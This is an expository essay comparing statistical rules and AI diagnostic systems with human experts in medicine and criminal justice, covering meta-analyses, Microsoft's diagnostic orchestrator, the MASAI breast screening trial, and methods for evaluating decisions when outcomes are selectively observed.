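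One advantage of a shared error is that a court can correct it everywhere at once. If the court discovers that its rule estimates the risk at 36% when the true rate is 30%, it can subtract six points. Five inconsistent judges would each need a different correction, and correcting for severity wouldn't reduce their pattern noise.

But a rule that detains all these defendants would prevent the court from discovering the error. Disagreement between judges helps reveal it, because a lenient judge releases some of the people a strict one would hold. Researchers rely on this when courts assign cases to judges at random, and BI Norwegian Business School reports that the method still gives nearly unbiased results even though judges aren't consistently strict or lenient. A court that replaced its judges with a single rule would lose that evidence, and might have to release some defendants whom the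 rule would detain to learn whether the rule was right.

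## Statistical rules against clinicians: what the studies found

Experts' private information may make up for the accuracy they lose to noise, so the only way to find out whether an expert or a rule predicts better is to test both on the same cases. This is easier in medicine than in court, because doctors usually learn what was wrong with a patient, or whether the patient survived, regardless of what they predicted. Researchers have run hundreds of these tests, and several teams have reviewed them. The reviews disagree, though less than their headline conclusions suggest.

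### The count of 136 studies

In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues published the best-known review, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies). Grove and Meehl had already described its methods and main result in 1996. The team looked for every study in English since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical predictions of health or behaviour, and found 136. The human judges ranged from people with no experience to medical subspecialists, and the rules ranged from a cut-off on a single score to early artificial intelligence programs.

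The team left out studies in which the two methods made predictions about different people, since one method might have had easier cases. They also left out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict, as Burgess's psychiatrists could, while the rule had to predict every case. They required one side to have all the information the other had, so that they would know which side had the advantage. In most of the studies the clinicians had everything the rule had and more, and the rule never had more than the clinicians.

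Many studies tested several clinicians or several formulas, so the 136 studies contained 617 comparisons. A 1965 study by Goldberg tried so many ways of combining the scores from a personality test that it could have dominated the average. The team therefore gave each study a single result. They converted hit rates and correlations to a common scale, on which zero means equal accuracy. They then calculated the difference for every pairing of a clinical with a mechanical prediction and took the median. A study counted for one side only if the median favoured that side by at least 0.1.

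That is a fairly large gap, equal to the difference between hit rates of 50% and 60%, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. For most middling hit rates it is 9 or 10 percentage points, so a study could count as a tie even if the rule got 80 more cases right in every 1,000.

In the 2000 version, 63 studies favoured the rule, 65 showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 favoured the clinician. The 1996 paper reports 64, 64 and 8, a difference too small to matter. If the two methods were equally good, the studies with a clear winner should have split about evenly, and 63 to 8 is far from even.

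The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common, such as a field or a kind of clinician, that would show where clinicians do better. Grove and Meehl, who had hoped to find one, attributed the exceptions to chance and to the extra facts the clinicians had. Some could still reflect real skill at a particular task, but only repeated studies of that task would show it.

Experience and professional training made little difference to how clinicians compared with the rule. Formulas with fitted weights did best, and simple sums of raw scores did less well. Dawes found that equal weights worked well, but he first put the facts on a common scale. In a sum of raw scores, the fact with the widest range of numbers has the most influence, whether or not it predicts anything.

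The 2000 paper also found that clinicians did worse relative to statistical rules when the information included a clinical interview. This is some evidence against the view that experts need to meet the person. Interviews may leave vivid impressions that clinicians weigh too heavily, but the studies with interviews could also have differed from the others in other ways.

In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a narrower meta-analysis of predictions by mental health practitioners. It drew 92 effects from 67 studies spanning 56 years and found statistical methods somewhat more accurate overall. In the most stringent sample, with 48 effects, they were 13% more accurate. If that gain is proportional, a formula would be right about 68 times for every 60 times a practitioner was. The gain varied with the setting, the type of prediction and formula, and the amount of information each side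 had.

### Diagnosis, where doctors often keep up

A later review of medical diagnosis was much less favourable to rules. In *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) concluded that rules were "rarely superior" to doctors' judgement. They found 31 studies of 13 conditions, from sore throats to blood clots in the lung. They compared the methods on two measures that matter to a hospital, the share of patients each method cleared of the disease and the share of those cleared patients who actually had it, rather than on a single accuracy score.

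In 41 comparisons, the doctors judged without seeing the rule's result. The figures Sanders and colleagues report for these comparisons can be sorted as follows.

| Result | Comparisons |
| --- | --- |
| Similar share missed, and the rule cleared more patients | 7 |
| Similar on both measures | 16 |
| Similar share missed, and the rule cleared fewer patients | 10 |
| The rule missed more and cleared no more | 4 |
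| One method missed less but cleared fewer patients | 4 |

Doctors did better in 14 comparisons and rules in 7, almost the reverse of Grove's result. But these results depend heavily on the threshold, as three studies of suspected pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) show. The Wells score adds up points for symptoms and medical history. The PERC rule rules out an embolism only if the patient has none of its warning signs.

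| Patients in study | Method | Patients with an embolism flagged | Other patients flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7,940 | Doctors | 69% | 30% |
| 7,940 | Wells score of 2 or more | 68% | 28% |
| 8,138 | Doctors | 71% | 31% |
| 8,138 | PERC rule | 96% | 75% |
| 607 | Doctors | 54% | 24% |
| 607 | Wells score of 2 or more | 79% | 43% |
| 607 | Wells score above 4 | 59% | 22% |

In the smallest study, 61 patients had an embolism. With the higher threshold, the Wells score missed slightly fewer embolisms than the doctors did and cleared slightly more patients, which the review counts as a tie. With the lower threshold, the score flagged about 15 more of the patients with an embolism than the doctors did, but also about 104 more of those without one. The review counts this as missing a similar share and clearing fewer patients, because 61 embolisms are too few to establish that the score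 was safer. Still, a hospital should prefer the lower threshold to the doctors if it considers a missed embolism more than about seven times as bad as a needless flag, as most hospitals probably do. By the same arithmetic, the PERC rule is better than the doctors only if a missed embolism is at least 24 times as bad as a needless flag.

The doctors' judgement in that small study was also part of the rule. Doctors counted as flagging a patient if they thought an embolism was more likely than any other diagnosis, and the Wells score gives points for the same opinion. So the study partly compared a doctor's opinion with a formula that combined that opinion with other facts. Meehl thought institutions should use experts' opinions in this kind of formula.

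Several features of the studies probably favoured the doctors. In 33 of the 46 comparisons in the full review, the doctors recorded their findings on a structured form that often listed the same items the rule used. Sanders and colleagues note that this can improve diagnosis, so these doctors may have been more accurate than doctors in ordinary practice.

Some doctors also took no risk by clearing a patient. In two of the three studies of ankle and foot injuries, the Ottawa ankle rules, which indicate who needs an X-ray, flagged more patients than the doctors did. But the doctors knew that their patients would have an X-ray anyway, or that they could order one at any time. In a French randomised trial, where the doctors' decisions determined who was X-rayed, emergency doctors X-rayed 99.6% of patients without the rules and 79% with them. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the rules should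 look at the trial's comparison, because it measured what doctors did rather than what they said they believed.

Other flaws favoured the rules. Researchers often calculated a rule's score after the event, when they may have known which patients had the disease. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects, so neither the conclusion "rarely superior" nor the tally of 14 to 7 is very reliable.

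### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Results are similar for prognosis, the prediction of what will happen to a patient. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, found 41 studies that compared doctors with prognostic models. The median AUC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors. Of 124 comparisons, the model did significantly better in 31, the doctors did significantly better in 35, and 58 showed no significant difference.

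These numbers are not directly comparable with Grove's. The 124 comparisons came from only 29 studies, so a study that tested one group of doctors against ten weak models could add ten results in the doctors' favour. Grove's method would have counted that study once. A count of this kind also mixes good models with bad ones, while a hospital can choose the best model already tested on similar patients.

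The doctors' predictions were less well calibrated than the models', though only four studies compared the two on this. In *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, Yang, Mullan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 34 studies, covering 33,657 patients, in which surgeons predicted deaths or complications after an operation. In three studies of heart surgery, surgeons predicted between 1.5 and 2 times as many deaths within about a month as actually occurred. The scoring tool in the same studies also overestimated deaths, but only by 22% to 30%.

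The largest of the three covered 5,099 patients, of whom about 3% died in that period. Surgeons ranked the patients by risk nearly as well as the tool did (an AUC of 0.73 against 0.78) but predicted a death rate of about 5%. If a surgeon refuses to operate when the risk of death is above 4%, this error could lead them to turn away a typical patient.

Surgeons may overestimate risk because they remember deaths more vividly than recoveries, or because they want to be cautious. Yang and colleagues also suggest that surgeons asked about the next 30 days may be thinking about the next year. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a study of leg amputations, surgeons gave separate estimates for 30 days and one year, and both were too high.

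When surgeons predicted complications instead of deaths, their estimates were closer to the true rate than the tool's in two of the three studies that allowed a comparison. The tools ranked patients better in five of the seven studies, but none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

### Violence and reoffending

The clearest recent evidence for rules comes from predictions of crime. In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) combined 31 studies, covering 45,673 judgements, that directly compared such tools with unstructured judgement. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgement. The advantage remained after they allowed for the risk of bias, and it held across different populations, settings and ways of measuring reoffending.

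*Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism* describes an earlier meta-analysis of 118 studies covering more than 45,000 people who had committed sexual offences. Tools that calculate a score by formula predicted best and unstructured judgement worst. Structured professional judgement, in which an assessor works through a list of risk factors and then forms an overall view, came in between.

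When clinicians adjusted the formula's scores, accuracy tended to fall, which supports Grove and Meehl's advice to override a formula only rarely. If some clinicians did spot a "broken leg", a rare fact outside the formula that justifies overriding it, their other adjustments more than cancelled the benefit.

Studies of newer models, which use machine learning, often report very high accuracy. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, reviewed 38 studies of models that predict violence, with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.99. Only three of the studies tested a model on people from another place or period, and one of those found that the model transferred poorly. Only eight studies reported calibration. Half of the 40 models had fewer than ten violent cases per predictor, while the usual standard for such methods is more than 20.

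With so few cases, even an AUC of 0.99 may be a poor guide to how well a model will do on new people. None of this affects the tools in Viljoen's review, but it means a prison can't assume a new model will have the same advantage.

### Where rules win and where they don't

Feedback probably explains part of the difference between fields. An emergency doctor who suspects an embolism sees many such patients and may have the scan result within hours, whereas a psychiatrist who predicts violence seldom learns whether it happened. In the machine-learning studies of violent reoffending, the average follow-up was nearly four years.

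*Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure* reports an extreme case from newborn care, in which nine specialists tried to predict which very small babies would fail to grow properly. Their AUC was 0.51, barely better than guessing, and they identified only 16% of the babies who did badly. They agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance, and agreement was not significantly higher among the more experienced specialists.

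Yang and colleagues describe a more direct test of feedback. Surgeons predicted complications for one set of patients, learned the true outcomes, and then predicted for a second set. Their AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.90, though the second set may have been easier, so feedback may not explain the whole increase. Experience alone helped less reliably. Junior surgeons in the same study predicted better than consultants, but consultants predicted better in three other studies.

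The type of task can't explain everything, because Grove's eight exceptions were not concentrated among medical doctors. The facts available to each side matter too. In *Comparing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction by Senior Emergency Resident's Judgment and Prognostic Models*, the score that did best used laboratory results the doctors had not seen when they made their predictions, but the doctors knew the patients' histories and had examined them. Grove's team would have excluded this study because each side had facts the other lacked. A hospital might still learn from it if its doctors have to decide before the laboratory results arrive.

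Studies that replace patients with written summaries have the opposite problem, because surgeons cannot use what they would notice at the bedside. The largest advantage for a tool in Yang's review of deaths after surgery came from such a study, which had only 30 cases.

The quality of the rule may also affect the result. *Updating the International Early Warning Score with frailty* cites a study in which a simple early warning score was worse than clinicians' judgement at predicting critical illness within three days. In Yang's review of complications, the two tools that ranked patients worse than surgeons did had AUCs of only 0.52 and 0.62. Sanders and colleagues included only rules that researchers had tested on a different population from the one used to build them. Grove and Meehl list no such condition, which may be another reason why rules did better in their count.

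A rule is most likely to predict better than experts if its developers had plenty of past cases, someone has tested it on people like the new ones, and the useful facts are already in the record. Rules also do better against experts who rarely learn how their predictions turned out. Doctors have a good chance of matching or beating a rule when they can see something important that it leaves out, or when a definitive test soon corrects their mistakes. For deciding whom to see first, a doctor's ranking may be as good as a model's. But if the decision depends on whether a risk is 3% or 5%, both the doctor's and the model's estimates need checking against actual outcomes.

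An institution can use both sources of information. Five of the studies in Yang's review used a formula to combine the surgeon's estimate with the tool's result. On average, the combined model's AUC was 0.07 higher than the surgeons' and 0.04 higher than the tool's, so the surgeons had information that the tool lacked. Showing surgeons the tool's result helped less. In a study of 150 emergency surgery cases, surgeons who saw it ranked patients better than they had without it, but not as well as the tool did alone.

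## AI diagnosis systems against doctors

The rules in the studies above used a few recorded facts to predict one thing, such as whether a patient had a blood clot in the lung. Meehl limited his claim to problems like this, with few possible outcomes and facts that could be recorded on a form. But large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a doctor's notes as written and name any disease in the textbooks. In two 2026 studies in the journal *Science*, they diagnosed difficult cases more accurately than doctors did.

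### How far Meehl's limit has moved

Algorithms can now use much of the information that only doctors used to have, as long as someone wrote it down. Meehl's formula for cinema visits failed because it had no variable for hip casts. A language model doesn't need such a variable and can take a cast into account if the notes mention it. The doctor still has information that nobody recorded, such as how ill the patient looks.

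The limit on outcomes is harder to remove. Recht's argument for rules relied on outcome rates for groups of cases with identical facts. No two sets of notes are identical, and "What is wrong with this patient?" has thousands of possible answers, so there are no rates to look up. The mathematics doesn't imply that a language model will match a doctor on such a question, so only tests can show whether it does.

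Language models are also less consistent than the older rules. Burgess's tally always gave the same man the same score, whereas a chatbot usually generates its words partly at random and may give a different diagnosis if a doctor asks the same question twice. A hospital could measure this noise with the kind of audit Kahneman ran on underwriters and reduce it by taking the most common of several answers.

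### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

Most medical AI receives a patient's symptoms, laboratory results and scans all at once, as Reuters explains in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). This makes the task easier, because someone has already decided which questions to ask and which tests to order. In the study that Microsoft's researchers published in *Science* in October 2026, whoever makes the diagnosis must also make those decisions.

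ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) describes a study that used 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 records of emergency department admissions. The doctor or AI system began with limited information about the patient and then asked questions or ordered tests. One AI system answered from the original record, and another compared the final diagnosis with the documented one. In the first version of the study, from June 2025, the answering system made up plausible results for tests that the patient's real doctors had never ordered, because a blank reply would have been a clue that the test was irrelevant.

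Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the roles in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). The first doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second chooses up to three tests per round. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth looks for cheaper tests that would be as informative, and the fifth checks the others' work.

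In one of the cases, a patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. Working alone, GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, concentrated on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. The orchestrator connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

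The orchestrator was right in 83.2% of the published cases and 80.3% of the emergency cases. The doctors, all generalists, were right in 36.1% and 46.8%.

Doctors scored higher when they could use reference material. In the 2025 version, 21 American and British doctors solved only about 20% of the cases, but The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that they had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. That is an artificial way to practise medicine, and the 2026 version partly corrected it. Doctors then scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), so references closed a little under a quarter of the gap between the doctors and the AI's 83%.

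Specialists might have closed more of the gap, but the study had no specialist teams. In a city hospital, a generalist who couldn't explain bleeding gums and repeated falls would refer the patient, so the orchestrator would replace a referral rather than one doctor's guess. The study's comparison fits a remote clinic better, where the doctor has no one to refer to.

### What the model contributed and what the tests cost

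The 2025 version, which used OpenAI's o3 model, lets us separate the orchestrator's contribution from the underlying model's. The researchers estimated costs by applying American prices to every visit and test.

| Who made the diagnosis (2025 version) | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors without references | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 79% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrator with o3 | 80% | $2,397 |
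| Orchestrator with o3, set for maximum accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Almost all the accuracy came from o3. At its ordinary setting, the orchestrator cut the cost of tests by about 70% with no loss of accuracy. At its most expensive setting, it raised accuracy by six or seven percentage points, and the tests cost slightly less than with o3 alone. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, likewise attributes most of the gains in the *Science* paper to the underlying models. In the *Science* paper, a version of the orchestrator designed to save money scored 81% on the published cases, and EconoTimes reports that its tests cost less than half as much as those of the systems it was compared with. The tests were simulated, so no hospital has yet made these savings.

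A language model may also have read the published cases during its training. In 2025 the researchers checked for this by scoring the 56 newest cases separately, and the AI did about as well on them as on the others. The result on the emergency records is further evidence against memorisation, because those records came from hospital files rather than a famous journal.

A test of forecasting, a different sort of open question, avoids the problems of memorised answers and weak opponents. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asks about events that haven't happened yet and compares bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* treats as a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year earlier it was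 20 points. Forecasters have to find the relevant facts themselves, whereas Meehl's experts and formulas were given them. But Metaculus still fixes the possible answers in advance, so its questions relax only one of Meehl's two conditions, while diagnosis relaxes both.

### What hard published cases leave out

Medical journals publish cases because they were puzzling and somebody eventually solved them. But medical students learn that symptoms in ordinary practice usually have a common cause, and The Stack asks whether Microsoft's system can do more than diagnose rare diseases.

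Good results on a test set full of rare diseases can be seriously misleading about general practice, where the base rate of those diseases is much lower. If one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a system wrongly flags 5% of the patients who don't, nearly all the patients it flags won't have the disease.

An accuracy of 83% on published cases is almost no evidence about that 5%. Every patient in the set was seriously ill, so the errors were all misidentified diseases, never false alarms in healthy people. The scoring also gave no credit for waiting a fortnight to see whether the symptoms went away, which is often the best decision in general practice.

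The emergency records are closer to everyday medicine, and the AI's lead on them was smaller, at about 33 percentage points instead of 47. The lead shrank mostly because the doctors did better on cases more like the ones they normally see. But the records include only patients whom a hospital had decided to admit. They leave out the people an emergency department examines and sends home, and a system that suspects rare diseases too often would do worst on those people.

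A case file also contains the results of work someone else has already done. The orchestrator had to ask about the scurvy patient's diet, but the answer was in the file only because a doctor had asked the same question and written down the reply. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions or are too ill to talk. ICT&health mentions earlier research in which general-purpose chatbots diagnosed poorly, and warns that success in a structured simulation may not carry over to everyday care.

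### Records from a real emergency department

Before 2025, most of the good results for language models came from case studies cleaned up for teaching. The other *Science* study, from April 2026, used the records of patients already treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the researchers graded diagnoses at three points, from triage, the first assessment in the emergency department, to hospital admission.

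At triage, when the record contained the least information, the AI gave the exact diagnosis or something very close to it for 51 of 76 patients (67.1%). The doctor it was compared with did so for 42 (55.3%). The margin is useful, but a few difficult cases could change it. Both sides worked from the written record, so the doctors didn't have whatever they would have learned from seeing the patient.

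The AI was out of date by the time the study appeared. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real-world ER patients in a new study* identifies it as a preview version of o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. Later models would probably do better on the same records. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told NPR that the main conclusion was that the method works with "the messy real-world data of the emergency department". That seems right about reading the data, but the study didn't test whether a doctor who received the AI's opinion would have treated any of the 76 patients differently.

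### Choosing tests and treatments

A diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to a better decision. Evidence from 2026 suggests that language models are less reliable at these decisions than at diagnosis, though the evidence is mixed. In another part of the April study, the AI scored 97% on diagnostic reasoning and 89% on management, which means deciding what to do for the patient. Doctors scored 74% and 34%. The AI did worse on management than on diagnosis, but its lead over the doctors was much larger. The drop from 97% to 89% is hard to interpret because the two exercises used different cases and marking schemes. The doctors' 34% may also partly reflect how much reasonable doctors disagree with any marking scheme for treatment.

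HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) summarises a study in which Arya Rao and colleagues tested language models on several stages of clinical reasoning. The models were very accurate at the final diagnosis but did worse at the differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the symptoms before the tests are done. Doctors use that list to decide what to test for. A model that leaves a disease off the list may still name it correctly once a scan has revealed it, but someone else must first think to order the scan.

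Language models can also order too much care. Across 200 cases, the tests and referrals they recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices (Xi, 2026, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*). This fits the table above, where o3 alone spent 2.6 times as much as the doctors. Microsoft's system was cheaper than doctors only when one of its five roles had the job of objecting to expensive tests. A hospital that gives its staff a chatbot without such a check should therefore expect higher costs.

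A model that orders more scans than doctors do may simply have a lower threshold, so the extra spending isn't necessarily a mistake. Whether the extra tests are worth it depends on what they find and on the loss ratio, and a comparison of costs measures neither. But a language model's threshold comes from its training, and the hospital never chose it. When a model gives an explicit probability, as ADNEX does for ovarian tumours, surgeons and patients can set the threshold themselves.

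### Trials with doctors and patients

Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (September 2026) reported a clinical trial of certified diagnostic software. Doctors who used it saved time, but their diagnoses were no more accurate. This result is disappointing compared with the figures from *Science*, but doesn't contradict them. Doctors may already be right about most ordinary cases, which leaves little for software to correct, and they can disregard a correct suggestion.

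If a clinic has a waiting list, doctors who make equally good diagnoses in less time can see more patients, including some whose illnesses would otherwise have gone untreated for longer. A study that reports only accuracy would not show this benefit.

In an emergency department trial, doctors used an accurate AI tool less and less as their shifts went on (Yesil, 2026, *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*). If tired doctors make more errors, they used the tool least when it could have helped them most. A test on stored records can't detect this decline, because no doctor has to remember to open the software.

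Microsoft plans a study in which patients at Beth Israel Deaconess will talk to the orchestrator while doctors assess them independently. The study will show how well the orchestrator works with real patients' answers, and it should include people with ordinary illnesses. But it will still only compare the orchestrator's opinions with the doctors'. To find out whether patients do better with the AI, researchers have to assign some of them to care with it and others to care without it.

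### MASAI, a trial of a whole screening system

The best example of such a trial comes from breast screening in Sweden, where the AI read images instead of notes. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read those with low or middling scores, and two read those with the highest. The radiologists could also see the spots the AI had marked as suspicious, and they decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

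So the trial compared two decision systems, rather than testing whether the AI reads mammograms better than a radiologist. The women came from a normal population, in which fewer than 1% had cancer. Hernström and colleagues reported the screening results in 2025. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, after two years in which missed cancers could come to light. A cancer diagnosed between one screening and the next is called an interval cancer.

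| Per 1,000 women screened | AI-supported | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women recalled | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 14.6 | 14.5 |
| Readings by radiologists | 1,155 | 2,075 |

Each row measures something the others don't. The number of needless recalls hardly changed, so the system didn't find more cancers simply by recalling more women. Interval cancers didn't increase, as they should have if the system had saved work by reading less carefully. Their fall from 1.76 to 1.55 could easily be chance, since the data are consistent with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to about a fifth more. The trial was designed to rule out a substantial increase, and it did so while reducing the number of readings by 44%.

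When one system finds more cancers than another with no more false alarms and less work, the choice between them barely depends on the loss ratio. A screening programme short of radiologists has an even stronger reason to switch, because it could use the time saved for women waiting for a biopsy.

The extra cancers raise one real doubt about the result. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. If the extra cancers had all been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by much more, so most of the extra cancers must have been ones that would have gone unnoticed for at least two years. They also complicate the reported rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it rises when screening finds more slow-growing cancers, even if it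 misses just as many fast-growing ones.

Finding a slow-growing cancer early may save a woman's life or lead to surgery for something that would never have harmed her. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that they hadn't spread into the surrounding tissue, and some in situ cancers never do. A cancer found at screening is a proxy outcome, recorded in place of the one that matters, which is a cancer that would have done harm. Longer follow-up can help to show whether some of the extra cancers were harmless. If both groups are screened the same way from now on and the AI was only finding cancers earlier, the total in the standard group should catch up. It may never do so if some of the extra cancers were harmless.

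## How to make a fair comparison when many outcomes are never seen

In the Swedish screening trial, researchers could follow every woman, including those the radiologists did not recall. But when a judge jails someone until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released, so a court can't tell whether the judge was right.

The problem got its name from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and four colleagues. A label is a recorded outcome, and labels are selective when they exist only for cases in which someone made a particular decision. A lender, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the lender's two kinds of mistake harm different people. If it approves a bad loan, it loses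 money and can count the loss, but if it refuses someone who would have repaid, the applicant suffers and the lender has no record of a mistake.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that doctors have long known a version of this problem as verification bias. Often only the patients whom doctors already suspect of having a disease get the definitive test. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a particularly serious case, in which treatment decisions after a cardiac arrest determine whose recovery anyone can observe. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient they expect never to wake, the patient dies and the doctors' forecast looks correct.

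Kleinberg and colleagues complain that the classic comparisons of psychologists with statistical rules largely ignored this problem. Burgess, for instance, could study only men whom Illinois had paroled.

### Where the judge and the algorithm disagree

Suppose a judge jails 200 of 1,000 defendants. An algorithm would also jail 200, but only 80 of them are the same people.

| | Algorithm would jail | Algorithm would release |
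| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge jailed | 80 (outcomes unseen) | 120 (outcomes unseen) |
| Judge released | 120 (60 offended) | 680 (40 offended) |

If the court followed the algorithm, it would jail 120 people whom the judge released, preventing 60 offences. It would also release 120 people whom the judge jailed, and anywhere from none to all of them might offend. The net effect is therefore between 60 fewer offences and 60 more.

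Suppose that released defendants with the same records as those 120 offend at a rate of 20%. If the jailed defendants offended at the same rate when released, they would commit 24 offences, and the switch would reduce offences by 36 overall. It would increase offences only if their rate were above 50%.

The judge and the algorithm jail the same number of people, so 36 fewer offences also means 36 fewer needless detentions. The algorithm is therefore better whatever the loss ratio, c.

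The other 760 cases don't affect the comparison, because the judge and the algorithm would treat them alike. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, show how much this narrows the uncertainty. If we calculate each side's errors separately, the judge and the algorithm could each make between 100 and 300, so the algorithm might make anywhere from 200 fewer errors than the judge to 200 more. But the extremes of that range treat the 80 people both would jail as dangerous when counting one side's errors and harmless when counting the other's. If we calculate the difference directly, those 80 people cancel out and the range narrows to between 120 fewer errors and 120 more.

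How much the missing outcomes matter also depends on what the court plans to do. If it only wants a warning when a judge is about to release someone very risky, it can estimate the benefit from people whom judges released, whose outcomes are all known. The missing outcomes become a problem when the court wants to release people whom judges now jail.

Selective labels can also make an algorithm less accurate, because it learns only from released defendants. A sound comparison would reveal the poor performance, so this problem is less dangerous than a bad comparison, which can make a poor algorithm look good.

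### Filling in the missing outcomes

The simplest remedy is to impute the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have offended at the same rate as released defendants with the same recorded facts. The 20% above was imputed this way, so it is reliable only if the judge had no useful information beyond those facts when deciding whom to jail.

Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo that judges can see but that isn't in the data. If judges never release young defendants with such a tattoo, the young defendants they do release all lack one, and their offending rate may greatly understate how often the young people in jail would offend. Suppose 60 of the 120 have tattoos, and 80% of those 60 would offend, compared with 20% of the others. The 120 would then commit 60 offences, and the algorithm's advantage would disappear.

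The doctors who treated patients with bleeding in the gut had information that wasn't in the records, so judges may have some too, such as the sight of a defendant's tattoo. Recording the same facts about more defendants wouldn't help, because the tattoo would still be missing from the data.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in missing outcomes where experts consistently agree. If every judge would jail a certain kind of defendant, an analyst could assume that those defendants would offend if released. This assumes that judges are right whenever they agree, so it is a poor way to test them, though it may be a sensible way to train an algorithm.

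### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues found a method, which they called contraction, that avoids guessing what people in jail would have done if released. It relies on some judges being more lenient than others.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each handle 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 130 offend, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 100 offend. The algorithm then picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to jail as well. If 50 of those 100 offended, 80 offenders remain among the other 800 people. That is 20 fewer than the strict judge's total, with the same number of people in jail. The calculation uses only people whom a judge released, so every outcome in it is known.

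The two judges must have similar cases. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who sat in the same courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week. Within these groups, which judge heard a case depended mostly on who was working that day, and defendants' recorded characteristics were unrelated to the judge's leniency.

The method also assumes that lenient judges aren't unusually good at using private information. If the lenient judge in the example jailed 100 people because of subtle signs of danger that the strict judge would miss, some of the result is due to that judge's skill.

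Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by using the behaviour of people released by the most lenient judges to predict the behaviour of people released by stricter judges. The predictions were about right. If the lenient judges had been better at detecting hidden danger, the people they released would have been safer than their records suggested, and the predictions would have underestimated the risk from people released by stricter judges.

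Contraction can't show what would happen if a court released people whom even the most lenient judges jail. The most lenient fifth of New York's judges released about 83% of defendants, so the method can't estimate the effects of a policy of releasing 95%.

### Reporting a range

When no method can recover the missing outcomes, researchers can report the range of results that those outcomes could produce. In the first example, the full range runs from 60 fewer offences to 60 more, which is too wide to be useful, but evidence from lenient judges can narrow it.

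Suppose lenient judges release three-quarters of defendants like the disputed 120, and 20% of those they release offend. At those rates, 90 of the 120 would be released and 18 of them would offend. Even if the other 30 would all offend, the total would be 48 offences, and the switch would still prevent 12 on balance. When Kleinberg and colleagues made a similar worst-case assumption about everyone the most lenient judges had jailed, 58% of the estimated fall in missed court dates remained.

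*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends that researchers set explicit limits on how much the seen and unseen cases could differ, and report the range of results those limits allow. In the first example, the algorithm prevents offences unless the jailed defendants would offend at more than two and a half times the rate of released defendants with the same records. People who know the court can then consider whether such a large difference is plausible. I think it might be if judges often hear about threats to witnesses that aren't in the data, but a factor of ten would be hard to believe.

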